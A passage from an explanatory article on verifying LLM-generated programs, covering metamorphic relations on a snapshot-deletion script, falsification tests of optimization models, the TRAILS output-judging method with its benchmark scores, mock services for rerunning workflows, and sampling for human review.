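| A | 40 days | None | Deleted | Kept |
| B | 70 days | None | Deleted | Deleted |
| C | 90 days | "Keep" | Deleted | Deleted |

The program deletes A, B and C with the lower limit and only B and C with the higher one. The relation holds, but the program wrongly deletes C both times. A program that deleted nothing would also satisfy the relation.

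Another relation does catch the fault: changing the capitalization of a tag shouldn't change which snapshots are deleted. With C's tag changed to "keep", the program deletes only A and B, so the relation fails. One relation can check millions of inputs, but to write it, a tester must already know the fact it depends on, which here is that colleagues don't distinguish "Keep" from "keep".

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test optimization models using relations taken from mathematics rather than guesswork. A computer solves these models to find, for example, the cheapest delivery plan. If a number in the request is a budget limit, raising it can't make the best plan worse. The tests gave no false alarms on 326 reference models and caught 56.1% of the core errors that the researchers introduced.

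They also prove that such tests cannot detect some errors. For example, if a model consistently doubles one cost, the results still move in the right direction whenever that cost changes, so every test that varies only one number passes.

The tests avoid false alarms only when the meaning of each number is known. When a language model extracted the meanings from the text, the tests raised 155 flags on models whose final answer was right. The researchers traced only 23.2% of these flags to real structural defects. Most of the others came from mislabelled numbers.

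### Judging outputs without seeing the code

TRAILS, the method that Tambon and Papadakis propose for a single program with no tests, gives a language model concrete results to judge instead of code. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the request and lists three scenarios that the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each scenario, and the system runs the program on them. If an input crashes the program, the model tries to repair the input, and the system discards it if the repairs fail.
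3. A model sees the request, one input and the program's output, and decides whether the output is right. It repeats this for each remaining input.
4. The system accepts the program if a large enough share of the outputs pass. A threshold of 80% worked best overall.

Hiding the code stops the judge from following the program's faulty logic. In one example, a judge that saw the code for a coin game traced its steps and approved it. When a judge saw only an input and the output "Bob", it worked out from the rules that Alice should have won.

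Tambon and Papadakis tested three mid-sized open models on two sets of contest problems. The first set uses tasks from LiveCodeBench and programs written by an older language model. The second, CoCoClaNeL, has harder problems and programs written by people. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance.

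| Judge | LiveCodeBench, reading the code | LiveCodeBench, TRAILS | CoCoClaNeL, reading the code | CoCoClaNeL, TRAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

TRAILS did better in every comparison, though it used 12 to 22 times as much text. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing these results, so the gains may be slightly overstated. On the harder set, the verdicts were still poor.

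TRAILS was also more lenient on that set. Across three runs, it consistently accepted 67 to 100 of roughly 150 correct programs, depending on the judge, while the same models reading the code accepted 33 to 48. But it consistently rejected only 59 to 77 of a similar number of wrong programs, while the models reading the code rejected 87 to 129. An evaluator worried mainly about destructive workflows might therefore prefer the judge that reads the code.

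Discarding inputs that crash the program can hide a fault. One program never finished when its first number was larger than its second, but worked otherwise. TRAILS discarded those inputs, and the judges approved the rest. TRAILS also misses faults in scenarios that the model doesn't list. For the snapshot program, the model would have to list a scenario with a tag spelled "Keep", and the judge would then have to guess whether the administrator wanted that snapshot protected.

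### Why workflows are hard to run twice

All these methods run programs repeatedly, and most workflows change the system they run on. If one version of the snapshot program deletes 40 snapshots, the next has none of them left to delete, so even two identical copies would appear to behave differently. The snapshots would also be lost, and the administrator would get an email from each run.

A mock EC2 account avoids this if it returns a fixed list of snapshots and records deletion requests without carrying them out. Every run must start from the same list and the same date, because the program calculates each snapshot's age from the current time. The evaluator can then compare the recorded requests. TRAILS uses a model to identify which outside services need mocks, but its experiments used contest problems, so they don't show how well this works for business software.

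Building a mock takes work for every service a workflow uses. If nobody can build one, a person has to read the workflow.

### What people still have to read

When versions disagree, someone has to find out why. This can be quicker than an ordinary review because they can start from one input and two different outputs. For example, the administrator could look at a snapshot that one version deletes and another keeps, and say whether it should be deleted. Someone also has to read the programs that violate a relation or fail TRAILS, and should check the relation or the judge's reasoning as well as the code.

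People also need to read a random sample of the programs that show no disagreement, drawn as a separate stratum. Suppose a model writes ten versions for each of 1,000 requests, and 200 of the requests have at least one faulty version. If comparing the versions detects two thirds of those 200, about 67 remain among the 867 requests with no disagreement, or 8%. At the 30% detection rate of Claude 4 Opus, 140 remain among 940, or 15%, which is not much below the original 20%. The evaluator can't tell which detection rate applies without having people read some of the programs that agree.
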